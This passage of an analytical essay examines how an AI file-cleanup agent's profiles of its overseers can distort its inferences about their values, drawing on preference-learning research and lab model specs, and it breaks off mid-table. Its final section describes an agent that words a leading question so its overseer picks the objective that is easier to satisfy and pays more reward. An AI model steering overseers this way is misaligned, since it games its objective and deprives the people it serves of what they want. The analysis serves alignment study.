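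One remedy is to compare decisions at the same b, after the agent has allowed for each person's reliability. Another is to supply evidence that doesn't come from the overseer, such as a signed note from the person who ran the survey. The note is equally reliable whether Ana or Ben is on duty, so a difference in decisions can't come from the agent trusting one overseer's answers less than the other's.

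Expertise can also change the consequences of an action. Ana would notice a missing folder and restore it from the recycle bin, while Ben might not notice until the bin was empty. Suppose a wrong deletion does 2 units of harm when someone catches it and 20 when nobody does. The agent can then reasonably delete a folder for Ana when the probability that deletion is right is above about 0.17, but for Ben that probability must be above about 0.67. This is a difference in circumstances, so it belongs in b.

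The chance that someone will catch a mistake could also be used to excuse almost any difference in treatment. A careful developer would make the agent record its estimate of that chance, so that people can compare it with how often Ana restores files. The word "expert" shouldn't lower the threshold by itself.

### Leakage and its three routes

Leakage is an effect of interaction-level adaptation on the system's ranking of outcomes that no real difference in people's preferences or circumstances justifies. The profile affects which questions the agent asks and how it explains them. The overseer reads these and answers, the agent forms its beliefs from the answers, and it ranks its actions by those beliefs. An unjustified effect can enter at several points along the way:

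| Route | What goes wrong | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Through the evidence | Tailored questions, or a wrong model of the answerer, give different conclusions about the same preferences | Ana's short question omits "archive it", which both she and Ben would have chosen |
| Through the person | Tailored questions or explanations change what the overseer wants, or how carefully they check | Ben gets so many reassuring paragraphs that he stops opening the folders |
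| Direct | With the same evidence about preferences, the profile alone changes the decision | With the same signed note on file, the agent deletes for an "expert" and keeps for a "novice" |

The formula above can detect only direct leakage, because it compares decisions at the same beliefs. To find leakage through the evidence, a tester would take two overseers who want the same thing, let the agent question each of them in its tailored way, and compare its conclusions over many cases. (Over one or two cases, ordinary slips by Ana or Ben would swamp the difference.)

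To find leakage through the person, the tester would take two overseers who start out wanting the same thing and, at the end, compare what they want and how they check. This comparison needs some judgment, because explanations are supposed to change people's minds. If Ben learns that nobody can repeat the survey and decides to keep the data, the explanation has worked as intended. But if he would have decided otherwise after reading the same facts in the version the agent writes for experts, then the way the facts were presented also affected his decision.

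An ordinary program leaks directly only if somebody writes a line of code that uses the profile in the wrong place, but in a language-model agent, the profile and the decision pass through the same network. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) reports Anthropic's current view that training a model even in quite narrow behavior often has broad effects on its understanding of who it is. It gives the example of a model trained always to recommend professional help when emotional topics come up, even when this isn't in the person's interest, which might generalize to caring more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. Similarly, a model trained to be brief with busy experts might learn that folders need less care when an expert is around. This particular lesson is speculative, but it shows how direct leakage could arise without anyone intending it.

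### Trying the definition on hard cases

The agent asks Ana less often than Ben because it expects interruptions to set her back more, so it makes more wrong deletions in her folders. It passes the test because it uses the same threshold for both overseers. Yet it reaches worse conclusions about Ana's folders than about Ben's, which looks like leakage through the evidence. The difference in asking is justified if Ana's profile is accurate and interruptions do set her back that much, but if the agent overestimates her impatience, the extra wrong deletions are leakage.

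Even a justified difference may be unfair, because Ana gets fewer interruptions while the whole team loses the files. The team could forbid the agent to delete anything without asking if there is more than a 10% chance that somebody wants it. An agent that was 80% sure nobody wanted a folder would then have to ask Ana, which has an expected value of 3, instead of deleting the folder at once, which has an expected value of 4. A team might well accept losing one point per folder in this example to protect everyone equally.

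The stakes change if the survey data belongs to someone outside the team, such as a researcher in another department who stored it there. Askell and colleagues distinguish principals, whose instructions Claude gives weight to and on whose behalf it acts, from third parties, whose interests it should still consider. They also ask Claude to respect users' right to make decisions "within their own life and purview", which for Ana includes her own drafts but not the researcher's data.

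If Ana really wants the researcher's data gone, the rule "do what this overseer wants" gives the wrong answer unless it is limited to her own things. The agent should still consider Ana's dislike of interruptions, and it needn't disturb her about a stranger's empty folder. But it should also weigh the researcher's loss, whatever Ana thinks the data is worth.

Risk tolerance is probably the trait most likely to be misclassified. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) first lists it with formality and level of detail as something that may shift with a person's expertise, urgency or emotional state. It later lists risk tolerance with political ideology and moral frameworks as part of what a person values.

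Both descriptions are reasonable, because "Ana is comfortable with risk" can mean several things. If she would rather have a few mistakes than many questions, the agent should ask her less. If she thinks old files rarely turn out to matter, that is a claim about the files, which the agent can check. The threshold for deletion should change only if losing a file matters less to her than to Ben, and then only for her own files. If the agent infers "risk tolerant" from Ana's short replies and lowers its threshold, it has mistaken her writing style for a value.

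Ben's wish for reasons is a preference, so an agent that satisfies it gives Ben something it doesn't give Ana. Strictly speaking, the outcomes then include the state of the drive and the conversation about it. This is harmless as long as the agent decides what to do with the files by a standard that doesn't depend on the profile, and then explains the decision in whatever way suits the person.

Adding a user's satisfaction with the explanation to the value of the action can make the agent choose a worse action. Suppose deleting a folder is better than keeping it by 1 point, but keeping it is much easier to explain, and Ben's satisfaction with that explanation is worth 2 points more. An agent that maximizes the sum will keep the folder for Ben and delete it for Ana, who doesn't read explanations. Ben asked to understand the decision, and the agent instead made a different decision that was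 easier to understand. But if Ben has to justify every deletion to an auditor, a deletion nobody can explain really is worse in his case, and keeping the folder would be correct.

The last case is the hardest to classify. Suppose that 70% of the team's novices really do want to keep old survey data, perhaps because they learn from it. Being a novice is then some evidence of what Ben wants, and Bayes' rule has no objection to using it. But consider what happens when Ben, who is right 75% of the time, looks at the folder and says "delete":

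| Starting chance that Ben wants the data kept | Chance that he wants it deleted, after he says "delete" | Expected value of deleting | What the agent does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 75% | 2.5 | Deletes |
| 70%, because he is a novice | 56% | −3.1 | Keeps |

In the lower row, a guess about novices outweighs what Ben just told the agent. The arithmetic is correct, and if the 70% figure is accurate, the agent will do better on average by using it. This formally passes the test, since the guess is part of b. Ben could still reasonably object that the agent is no longer responding to him as an individual. Developers can avoid this by keeping facts about how a person communicates out of the estimate of what that person wants. The estimate loses some accuracy, but the profile can no longer change decisions by being counted as evidence of those wants.

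The case for using the guess is even weaker on a shared drive, because the agent is trying to find out what the team wants and can infer very little about that from Ben being new.

### The case for personal values

Not everyone agrees that values should stay the same across people. Gârbacea argues that language models should learn each person's preferences instead of a pooled set. Her case comes down to four premises:

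1. People's preferences really differ, and much of the disagreement among annotators reflects this rather than error.
2. No way of combining different preferences into one reward function is neutral about values.
3. Serving people according to their own preferences helps those in the minority without harming the majority.
4. Developers can manage the dangers by setting universal safety constraints and personalizing only inside them.

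Gârbacea supports the claim that preferences differ with examples such as concise or detailed explanations, formal notation or intuitive analogies, and the different needs of a software engineer and a student. Few people would dispute these examples, but nearly all of them concern the interaction. An agent could adapt to all of them while treating the survey data identically. The stronger claim, that values themselves are personal, depends on her other examples, such as privacy, ideology and moral frameworks. That claim is also plausible, though averaging over people's views on privacy is a different kind of mistake from averaging over their formatting preferences.

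Gârbacea draws on Arrow's impossibility theorem, a 1950 result in voting theory, for the claim that no combination is neutral. The theorem proves that no method of turning individual rankings into a collective one can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions at once, including that no single person dictates the result. She acknowledges that the theorem doesn't carry over directly to reward models, which work with continuous scores, and uses it only as motivation.

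The conclusion seems right even without the theorem, but personalization does not escape it when people share an outcome, such as whether the drive contains the survey data. An agent that follows whoever is on duty still combines Ana's and Ben's preferences, by making each of them a dictator during their shift.

The claim that nobody loses also holds only when one person reads the reply. If Ana gets formal answers and Ben gets casual ones, neither is worse off. Gârbacea also cites gains of 15% to 30% for personalized models on LaMP, a benchmark of personalized language tasks. Those gains are real, but a better answer to one person's request doesn't show what to do when satisfying Ana deprives Ben of his files.

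Gârbacea proposes "bounded personalization" to manage the dangers of filter bubbles, value lock-in and psychological manipulation. She also describes reward models that separate a universal part from a user-specific part. If the agent simply adds the two parts, and the universal part favors keeping a file by 1 while Ana's part favors deleting it by 3, the total favors deleting it. A bound therefore has to work as a constraint that personal preferences can't outweigh, however strong they are.

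### An experiment with value profiles

In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) built a system that deliberately personalizes values. They had 959 people in the United States complete a 57-item questionnaire based on the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Each item describes a person, and respondents rate how similar that person is to them. The answers give a score for each of 19 values, such as security or achievement, relative to the respondent's own average. The researchers then chose 152 of these people's profiles that differed as much as possible from one another.

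When a request comes in, a language model rates how relevant each value is to it, as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies this rating by the person's score and selects the two values with the highest results. Suppose someone asks whether to leave a steady job for a start-up, and the relevant values are these:

| Value | Relevance to the request | Person's score | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
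| Security | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Achievement | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Stimulation | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The system would steer its advice toward security and achievement and tell the model to give stimulation less weight. If every value has a relevance of zero, as with a purely factual request, the system doesn't steer its advice.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh tried three ways of steering the model. The first put the two selected values in the prompt. The second also shifted the model's internal activity toward those values as it wrote. The third combined the prompt with a small set of extra weights trained for each value. They compared these with models given no information about the person, demographic information such as age and political affiliation, or the complete value profile. The requests came from 1,501 invented dilemmas in which two values conflict.

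All three methods matched people's value profiles better than the comparison models did, and combining the extra weights with the prompt worked best. The model with the complete profile did worse than the models with only two selected values, so a developer who wants personal values shouldn't just give the model everything it has on file about Ana. The demographic version also did worse, which fits a warning the researchers cite from Kirk and colleagues (2024) that treating members of a group as alike risks stereotyping and algorithmic profiling. The methods worked least well for self-enhancement values, which in Schwartz's scheme include power and achievement, so people with those priorities benefited less.

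The study shows that developers can change which values a model's advice expresses, but it is weaker evidence that they should. The researchers measured how well the responses matched the profile and explicitly did not try to predict what people would choose. They also had the dilemmas written so that both sides were about equally defensible. That suits a study of value conflict, but it means that the profile never pulled the model toward a clearly worse answer. In a sample of real conversations with a chatbot, 25% of the requests for personal advice involved a value conflict.

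This kind of adaptation isn't necessarily leakage, because people reported the values themselves and the advice was about their own lives. But the cleanup agent's profile records how Ana communicates rather than what she values, and the files aren't only hers. The step that leaves value-neutral requests alone might not protect the survey data either, since a model could label "tidy the drive" as either mechanical or a matter of security.

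### What the laboratories promise

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives every instruction a level of authority. Root rules are fixed. Below them, in descending order, are system-level instructions (set by OpenAI), developer instructions, user instructions, and guidelines. A user can override a user-level default only by saying so, but context or the user's history can override a guideline implicitly. For example, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing.

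In the same document, OpenAI commits to a rule that personalization should never override anything above the guideline level, except where the law requires it. The rule covers OpenAI's own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. OpenAI encourages developers who build on its models to follow the rule but doesn't require them to, so it probably wouldn't apply to Ana and Ben's agent.

The rule is similar to the distinction between interaction and objective, but not identical. The levels sort instructions by who can change them, and a guideline may concern more than style. OpenAI also allows system-level rules to vary with a user's characteristics, such as age. A stricter rule for a fifteen-year-old can be appropriate because age affects what might harm someone.

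Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October 2026 version with the earlier one and found the chain of command fundamentally the same and the "red-line principles" unchanged. The 2025 commitment on personalization appeared under that heading, so it presumably still stands. The principle that a model should control and communicate its side effects, which bears directly on file cleanup, has changed from a root rule to a user-level one. Ana can therefore waive it by saying so, but an agent still can't infer a waiver from her impatience.

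Several rules in the new subsection on context and memories address the hard cases above. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a model should not:

- use a piece of context merely because it is available;
- treat a one-time request as a lasting preference, unless the user says it is one;
- confuse what the user said with what the model inferred;
- let an inferred preference override an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level.

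If Ana once wrote "just delete it" about some old exports, that doesn't give the agent standing permission to delete survey data. And if Ben tells the agent to delete a folder, it shouldn't override him based on a guess about what novices want. KIberblick gives the example of an agent that pays bills automatically but checks with the user when the bank details have changed. The cleanup agent could likewise delete duplicate drafts without asking but check before deleting the raw data.

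A similar restriction applies to predictions about people. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI allows the model to consider what a user might decide on reflection, but not to treat that prediction as "a decision the user has already made". An agent that is 95% sure Ana would approve a deletion may mention this when it asks her, but it shouldn't record the prediction as her approval. A strict reading would rule out some of the deletions that the agent would make silently under the value-of-information calculation, unless Ana has already authorized them.

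OpenAI also wants users never to have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalization, KIberblick reports. Checking this takes the same kind of comparison as the test above, with an empty profile in place of the second one. A user like Ana can't easily make that comparison, because she sees only the answer her own profile produced. The model is supposed to explain fully and accurately how it used the context, but it may not be able to. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the rulebook.

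Anthropic relies less on levels of authority and more on character. Its constitution, by Askell and colleagues, lets Claude adapt its tone while its values stay fundamentally stable. The constitution describes good values as genuine care and ethical motivation, together with the practical wisdom to apply them to real situations, rather than as one list of correct values for everybody. It adds a few hard constraints and respect for users' choices about their own affairs. This approach includes all three readings of "the same values": a stable character that weighs everyone's interests, a rule of deferring to people about their own lives, and limits that apply to all.

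Askell and colleagues acknowledge that judgment, though it adapts to new situations better than rules do, is less predictable and harder to evaluate. If the agent keeps the survey data for Ben and deletes it for Ana, a reviewer could at least use a fixed rule to tell who was treated wrongly. When the agent uses judgment, the reviewer has to work out whether it responded to a real difference between the cases or to the profile.

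### Where the disagreement remains

The best objection to personalized values is that many outcomes are shared. Gârbacea's answer is to set bounds, which would stop an agent from helping one user drastically harm another. But almost everything an ordinary agent does, such as handling three-year-old survey data, falls within those bounds. If its values can vary freely there, Ben can lose his files because the agent was following Ana's values while she was on duty. The developer therefore has to limit what personalization applies to, as well as how far it goes, so that Ana's preferences govern her own drafts and the replies that only she reads.

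Using one set of values for everyone raises the question of whose values they are. Gârbacea points out that annotators are disproportionately English-speaking, Western and educated, and cites research in which language models' answers matched the opinions of liberal, educated, Western groups more closely than those of other groups. A system can pass the profile test and still be unfair, because it can apply the same biased ranking to everybody.

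That objection is correct, but it is more a reason to fix a badly chosen ranking than to make the ranking depend on the profile. If the team thinks the agent undervalues raw data, the team can correct the ranking for everyone. Letting the agent be more careful with novices' folders would help Ben only while he is on duty, and only until the agent reclassified him as an expert. When people are deciding about their own lives, a shared rule already gives them different results without inferring what they want from their patience or expertise.

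Neither answer settles what the agent should do if Ana and Ben, both fully informed, still disagree about the survey data. The team has to choose whether the owner of the files decides, a majority decides, or the agent keeps whatever anyone objects to losing. Each of these procedures favors somebody. An advantage of keeping the data until Ana and Ben agree is that the agent can still delete it later.

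## How errors about the overseer become errors about values

An agent can treat Ana and Ben unequally even if it has no incentive to. To tailor a question, it needs a model of how well the person answering knows the files, how often they make mistakes, and which options they will notice. It then uses the same model to interpret the answer. Ana's behavior alone doesn't distinguish her habits from her preferences, so the agent can't rely on it to find and correct errors in its model of her habits. An error about how she answers can therefore become an error about what she wants.

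### A wrong estimate of reliability

Suppose that Ana and Ben both value keeping an old project folder 1 more than deleting it, and that both have a beta of 1. By the Boltzmann formula, each of them picks "keep" 73% of the time. The agent has asked both of them about hundreds of similar folders, so it knows this figure well. To get from the figure to the preference, it solves the formula for the gap, as Freedman and colleagues do:

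gap in value = ln(P / (1 − P)) / beta

P is the share of "keep" answers and ln is the natural logarithm. With P at 0.73, the logarithm is 1, so the inferred gap is 1 divided by the beta in the profile. Suppose the profile lists Ana as an expert with a beta of 2 and Ben as a novice with a beta of 0.5. Keeping a folder also carries a storage penalty of 1, which the agent subtracts itself.

| Beta in the profile | Inferred gap | Gap minus storage cost | What the agent does |
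| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 (Ana) | 0.5 | −0.5 | Deletes |
| 1 (the truth) | 1 | 0 | Either |
| 0.5 (Ben) | 2 | 1 | Keeps |

The agent deletes Ana's folders and keeps Ben's, although the two users want the same thing and gave the same answers. At this storage cost, keeping and deleting are equally good. But if storage costs 0.75, the agent should keep both users' folders and still deletes Ana's, and if it costs 1.5, the agent should delete both and still keeps Ben's.

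If the agent overrates Ana's reliability, it underestimates how strong her preference is, because a very reliable person who still picks "delete" a quarter of the time must be nearly indifferent. When the agent has only one answer from her, the same error mostly makes it too sure which option she prefers.

Dividing by the wrong positive beta never changes which option the agent takes Ana to prefer, and if her beta is off by the same factor on every question, the agent still ranks her outcomes in the right order. The error matters when the agent weighs her preference against something measured separately, such as storage costs or Ben's preferences, or when her reliability varies by topic. Ana may know the survey data well and the video exports badly, and as Liu and colleagues point out, a single beta for each annotator can't represent this. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*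 argues that reliability should depend even on the particular response. If a question invites a bias and the system discounts every answer to it, it also discounts answers from people who avoided the bias.

Pooling people with different betas causes a related distortion. Freedman and colleagues cite a proof by Shirali and colleagues (2025) that no single Boltzmann model can represent a mixture of such people. Suppose half the answers come from someone with a beta of 3 and half from someone with a beta of 0.5. Together they pick the better option 79% of the time when the gap between the options is 1, and 94% of the time when it is 4. A single beta of 1.31 fits the first figure, but with that beta the second figure implies a gap of only 2.1. The system would then infer that the team cares roughly twice as much about the second choice as the first, when it cares four times as much.

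### Why more answers don't settle it

Hundreds of answers didn't help in the example because the agent already knew how often Ana and Ben would say "keep". Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the problem is general. They describe a person as a reward function and a "planner" that turns it into behavior. The planner includes all of the person's skill, bias and error. For any reward function and any behavior, some planner turns one into the other, because one can always choose a planner that ignores the reward function and simply produces the observed behavior.

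Suppose Ben always says "keep" about raw data and "delete" about exports. At least three pairs fit:

| What Ben wants | How he chooses | What he says |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw data kept, exports deleted | Picks what he values more | Keep the data, delete the exports |
| Raw data deleted, exports kept | Picks what he values less | Keep the data, delete the exports |
| Nothing in particular | Follows a habit | Keep the data, delete the exports |

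Even an agent that could predict every answer Ben will give couldn't tell these apart. If it settled on the middle row, it would delete the survey data to please him.

The natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair, in any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. The perverse pair is about as simple as the true one, because it only adds two minus signs. Pairs like the one in the bottom row are among the simplest of all. The true account of a person is probably much longer, since it has to include the details of human error, such as why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. (Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but don't prove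 it, and they label it a conjecture.)

They conclude that a system needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions that observation can't supply about what people want or how they choose. One example is "People usually pick what they prefer", which is contained in the Boltzmann formula with a positive beta. People constantly judge one another irrational and often agree, so they must already share some normative assumptions.

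Knowing how someone reaches a decision would also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice calling Bob's bet at poker. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. Someone who could inspect her reasoning could tell which, provided they knew what each part of it stood for.

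No sensible engineer would build an agent that assumes Ben picks what he values less, but the theorem still matters because any agent must make assumptions about its overseer that the data can't settle, and the profile supplies many of them. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) estimates rewards and annotators' reliability together. The annotators' answers depend only on reliability multiplied by reward, so the paper has to fix part of the reliability scale in advance. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), which infers preferences from moves in a game, notes that different combinations of preferences and decision-making flaws can explain the same moves.

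*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how accurate the model of the person has to be. It shows that in problems with continuous actions, an arbitrarily small error in the model can lead the system to infer a wildly wrong reward function. However, the proof relies on a person whose behavior differs from the model at exactly the actions the system observes, which is unlikely in practice. Under a smoothness condition, the expected squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model, so a better model guarantees a tighter limit on the reward error. Roughly, the condition is that as an outcome becomes more valuable, an action that has become less attractive never becomes more attractive again. Many natural biases satisfied this condition in the paper's experiments.

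Hong and colleagues assume that the data would identify the true reward if the model of the person were correct, so their result doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann. It supports working on the profile, but a starting assumption is still needed.

### The case that tailored questions are harmless

If the agent has the right model of how people answer and chooses each question using only its records, its choice of questions doesn't affect how it should interpret the answers. This is a good objection to worrying about tailored questions in particular.

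Let theta stand for one possible set of values. The probability of the whole record, given theta, is a product with two factors for each question:

P(record given theta) = product over k of [P(question k given the earlier record) × P(answer k given question k and theta)]

The agent doesn't know theta, so theta can affect its choice of question only through the earlier answers, which are already in the record. The first factor is therefore the same for every theta. Bayes' rule multiplies this expression by the prior probability of theta and divides by the total for all possible thetas. The question factors appear in both the numerator and the denominator, and they cancel:

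P(theta given record) = P(theta) × product of P(answer k given question k and theta) / the same expression summed over all thetas

For example, suppose the agent assigns equal probability to "keeping is better" and "deleting is better", and Ana answers correctly 95% of the time. She says "keep". If the agent had a 10% chance of asking her, the weights for keeping and deleting are 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.0475 and 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0025, so the probability that keeping is better is 0.95. If it had a 90% chance of asking, the weights are 0.4275 and 0.0225, and the probability is still 0.95.

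Ellis and colleagues work in this setting, where each question depends only on earlier questions and answers. A fixed profile can also count as part of that record. Tailored questions may then leave the agent more certain about Ana's wishes than about Ben's, but the agent doesn't need to correct for having tailored them.

The argument fails if information about the person's wishes influences the questions without getting into the record. Suppose Ana asks an engineer to stop the agent from bothering her about folders she has decided to save, and the engineer does so without recording it. The lack of questions about those folders is now evidence that she wants them, but the agent ignores that evidence. The argument also depends on questions not changing what the person wants, and it doesn't cover an agent that picks questions to get a particular answer.

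A correct model of the answers, including which options the person was choosing between, is probably the hardest condition to meet. Suppose Ana would most like to archive a folder, but the agent's short question offers only "keep" or "delete", and she says "delete". If the agent later reads this answer as a choice among "keep", "archive" and "delete", it will conclude that she would rather delete the folder than archive it. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies such errors. In the worst cases, the system takes a person's feedback as strong evidence for the opposite of what they want. Some of these errors do much less harm than others, so a designer who is unsure which options a person noticed can try to err in the safer direction.

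Other mistakes concern how the person chooses. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares systems given a correct model of a simulated person's irrationality with systems that always assume a Boltzmann chooser. The wrong assumption did much more damage than the irrationality itself. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward because they can't see a larger one farther away. The system assumes they could see both, so it infers that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one.

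### When the model has the wrong shape

A system can also reach different conclusions about identical preferences even when everyone answers perfectly. Let x be the share of a folder's contents that exists nowhere else, from 0 to 1. Suppose Ana and Ben both value a folder at x squared and report that value exactly, but the agent assumes that value is linear in x and fits the best line to their reports.

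Since Ben is new, the agent starts him on easy folders, with x spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. Ana dislikes trivial questions, so the agent asks her only about folders with x between 0.5 and 1. Ben's answers give a line with slope 0.5, and Ana's give a line with slope 1.5.

| x | True value for both | Predicted from Ben's answers | Predicted from Ana's answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | −0.04 | −0.54 |
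| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.08 | −0.17 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.96 |

If storage costs 0.4, the agent should keep a folder with x at 0.75. It keeps the folder when Ana is overseeing it but deletes it when Ben is. Thousands more questions from the same ranges would only make the agent more confident in both lines.

The choice of questions still cancels out of Bayes' rule. But the agent is comparing only straight lines, none of which is right, and the line that fits best depends on where it asked. If it had assumed a multiple of x squared, it would have reached the same correct curve from either set of answers.

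Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, use a similar curve to introduce their study of active learning, in which a system chooses its own questions. In their simulations, choosing informative questions helped a system with a suitable model learn faster than asking random ones. When the truth was a curve and the model was a line, choosing informative questions led to worse predictions than asking at random. In general, this disadvantage was larger for worse models.

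They found the same pattern in a simulated test of people's preferences. Each simulated person accepted or declined gambles drawn from a set of 200, and the system had to learn how they would respond to the whole set. The system assumed expected utility theory, in which people weigh each outcome by its probability. When the simulated people chose that way, adaptive questions worked well. When they followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices better, the system predicted their choices less accurately with adaptive questions than with random ones. This is close to the cleanup agent's situation, except that the agent would choose questions to suit the person as well as to learn quickly.

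Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025) point out in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* that a system that chooses its own questions relies on its model twice, to choose the questions and to interpret the answers. If it also chooses whom to ask, it relies on the model a third time. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023), a system with 21 simulated teachers learned best when it used their betas to decide whom to ask, rather than always asking the most reliable one. A wrong beta could therefore lead a system to ask the wrong person and then misinterpret the answer.

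Tang and colleagues derive an upper bound on the error of a system with a wrong model. The bound grows with the largest ratio between how often a type of case comes up in use and how often the system asked about it. If folders with mostly unique contents make up 20% of what the agent has to decide but 2% of what it asks Ben, the ratio is at least 10. The actual error need not be ten times as large, but the guarantee is that much weaker. If the agent never asks about such folders, the bound gives no guarantee.

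### When the profile itself is wrong

Unlike the straight line, a model can have the right form and still lead a system astray if the system starts with a mistaken belief about the person. Sloman, Bharti and colleagues (2023) analyze this case in *Bayesian Active Learning in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters*. A nuisance parameter is a quantity that affects the data but isn't what the learner is trying to estimate. For the cleanup agent, Ben's values are the target and his answering habits are the nuisance.

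Suppose Ben rates how much the team needs a folder, and he habitually adds 4 points to the true value out of generosity. The true value is 3, so he says 7. According to the agent's profile of him, he adds only 1 point, so the agent concludes that the folder is worth about 6. If it had initially guessed 4, it would have been more accurate without his answer.

Sloman, Bharti and colleagues prove that under some conditions this effect has no limit, so however many answers the agent plans to collect, a large enough mistake about the nuisance would leave it worse off than before it asked. Learning about the nuisance reduces the danger, but the questions that reveal most about the values may reveal nothing about the nuisance. A system that chooses questions only to learn the values can even drift farther from the truth as it collects more answers. An agent that saves Ana's time by never asking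 questions to check her profile runs this risk.

Estimating values and reliability together can work if the data are varied enough. Liu, Lu and Sun prove that their method converges when it starts close enough to the truth and the annotators' features are only weakly related to the questions. They expect this weak relationship in ordinary data collection, where who answers is independent of what they are asked. Tailoring deliberately removes that independence. If Ana gets all the hard questions and Ben all the easy ones, it is hard to tell whether a high error rate reflects the person or the questions.

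Some methods don't use profiles of people. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each comparison a reliability weight, from 1 (the answer matches the true preference) to 0 (it is the opposite). Because a model with one free weight per answer could fit any set of answers, the method has to assume that most comparisons are reliable. That seems reasonable for a large pool of annotators, but less safe for a new employee answering questions about files he has never seen. If most of his answers are wrong, the method may treat the correct ones as errors.

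### Calibrating the profile

The most direct remedy is to calibrate the profile with questions for which the agent already knows the gap in value. It can then solve the same formula for beta, as Freedman and colleagues do:

beta = ln(P / (1 − P)) / gap in value

Estimating beta accurately takes many questions. On 20 questions, each with a gap of 1, a person with a true beta of 1 could easily get 13 or 17 right, which would put the estimate at 0.62 or 1.73. That range is wide enough to change the storage decision above. With 200 questions, the typical range narrows to about 0.85 to 1.15, but asking Ana that many test questions is impractical. The questions must also be hard enough for her to get some wrong, because a perfect score gives an infinite estimate of beta.

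It is also unclear where known values would come from. Freedman and colleagues could estimate the reliability of COVID-19 tests because researchers had measured how often the tests detect an infection. No such measurement exists for how much a team cares about its survey data. The agent could test whether Ben recognizes a duplicate file, but someone good at spotting duplicates may still give careless answers about which files matter.

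*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) uses money as a known quantity. It adds different payments to the options, estimates each person's beta from their choices, and divides their apparent values by it. But if a dollar means more to Ben than to Ana, the correction will make his other preferences look weaker than hers.

Anchor questions, which every overseer answers, don't require a known gap. Suppose Ana picks the better option on an anchor question 95% of the time and Ben 62%. The logarithms in the formula are then 2.94 and 0.49, so if the gap is the same for both, Ana's beta is six times Ben's. In a simulation with two teachers whose betas were 0.01 and 1, Freedman and colleagues rescaled the larger estimate to 1 and recovered the betas with a mean squared error of 0.061. They call this accurate, although the typical error is about 0.25.

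But if Ben is as reliable as Ana and cares a sixth as much about the anchor question, his answers will look the same as if he cared equally and were less reliable. Using several anchors on different subjects helps somewhat. If Ana's logarithm is about six times Ben's on every anchor, a difference in reliability could plausibly explain it. If hers is six times his for survey data but equal for video exports, either they value different things or his reliability depends on the subject, and one beta for each person is not enough.

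Anchors also protect against a model of the wrong shape if they cover the whole range of folders, since Ana and Ben then answer at least some questions from the same range. Tang and colleagues tested a more elaborate version, choosing questions that were informative, resembled the cases the system would face later, and were likely to offset the model's error. This gave the best predictions in all three of their main experiments. In two of them, it also produced the least representative set of questions, so resemblance to later cases isn't all that matters. None of the experiments involved people's preferences.

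Assuming that answers are noisier than they are can help too. In the linear simulations by Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, raising the assumed noise tenfold removed the penalty for adaptive questions, but the same number of answers then supported weaker conclusions. Assuming more noise isn't always cautious, though. In the storage example, assuming that Ben's answers were noisier than they were doubled his apparent preference.

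Reliability estimates can also reflect prejudice. Freedman and colleagues warn that estimated betas could correlate with seniority, education or cultural background, so that the system rarely asks some groups. They suggest auditing the estimates and constraining how the system distributes its questions. If the cleanup agent gives Ben a low beta because he is new, it will seldom ask him anything, and so will seldom get the answers that could show the estimate was wrong.

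Where calibration is impractical, the agent can at least keep its uncertainty about the profile. If it considers a beta of 0.5 and a beta of 2 equally likely for Ana, it can recognize that her preference for keeping a folder might be worth 2 or only 0.5, and that the decision at a storage cost of 1 depends on which beta is right. It can then keep the folder for now, or use one of the few questions it can ask Ana on an anchor. An agent that stored only "expert, beta 2" will delete the folder without registering any doubt.

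## When choosing the question means choosing the objective

An agent with accurate profiles of Ana and Ben can still end up with the wrong objective if some answers make its work easier than others. Suppose the team wants its old files either deleted or all sorted and labeled. Deleting is quick, so an agent with that objective can expect a reward of 10. Sorting is slow, so an agent with that objective can expect only 1. If the agent chooses how to ask Ana, and her answer determines its objective, it can expect a higher reward when she answers "delete".

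Suppose the AI can word its question in two ways and thinks Ana is equally likely to want the old files deleted or sorted. If it asks "OK to clear out the old stuff?", she says yes 95% of the time when she wants them deleted, but also 85% of the time when she wants them sorted, because she is busy and the question sounds routine. If it asks a neutral question that describes both options, she answers correctly 90% of the time.

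| Wording | Chance that the objective becomes "delete" | Reward the agent can expect | Chance that the objective is what Ana wants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leading | 90% | 9.1 | 55% |
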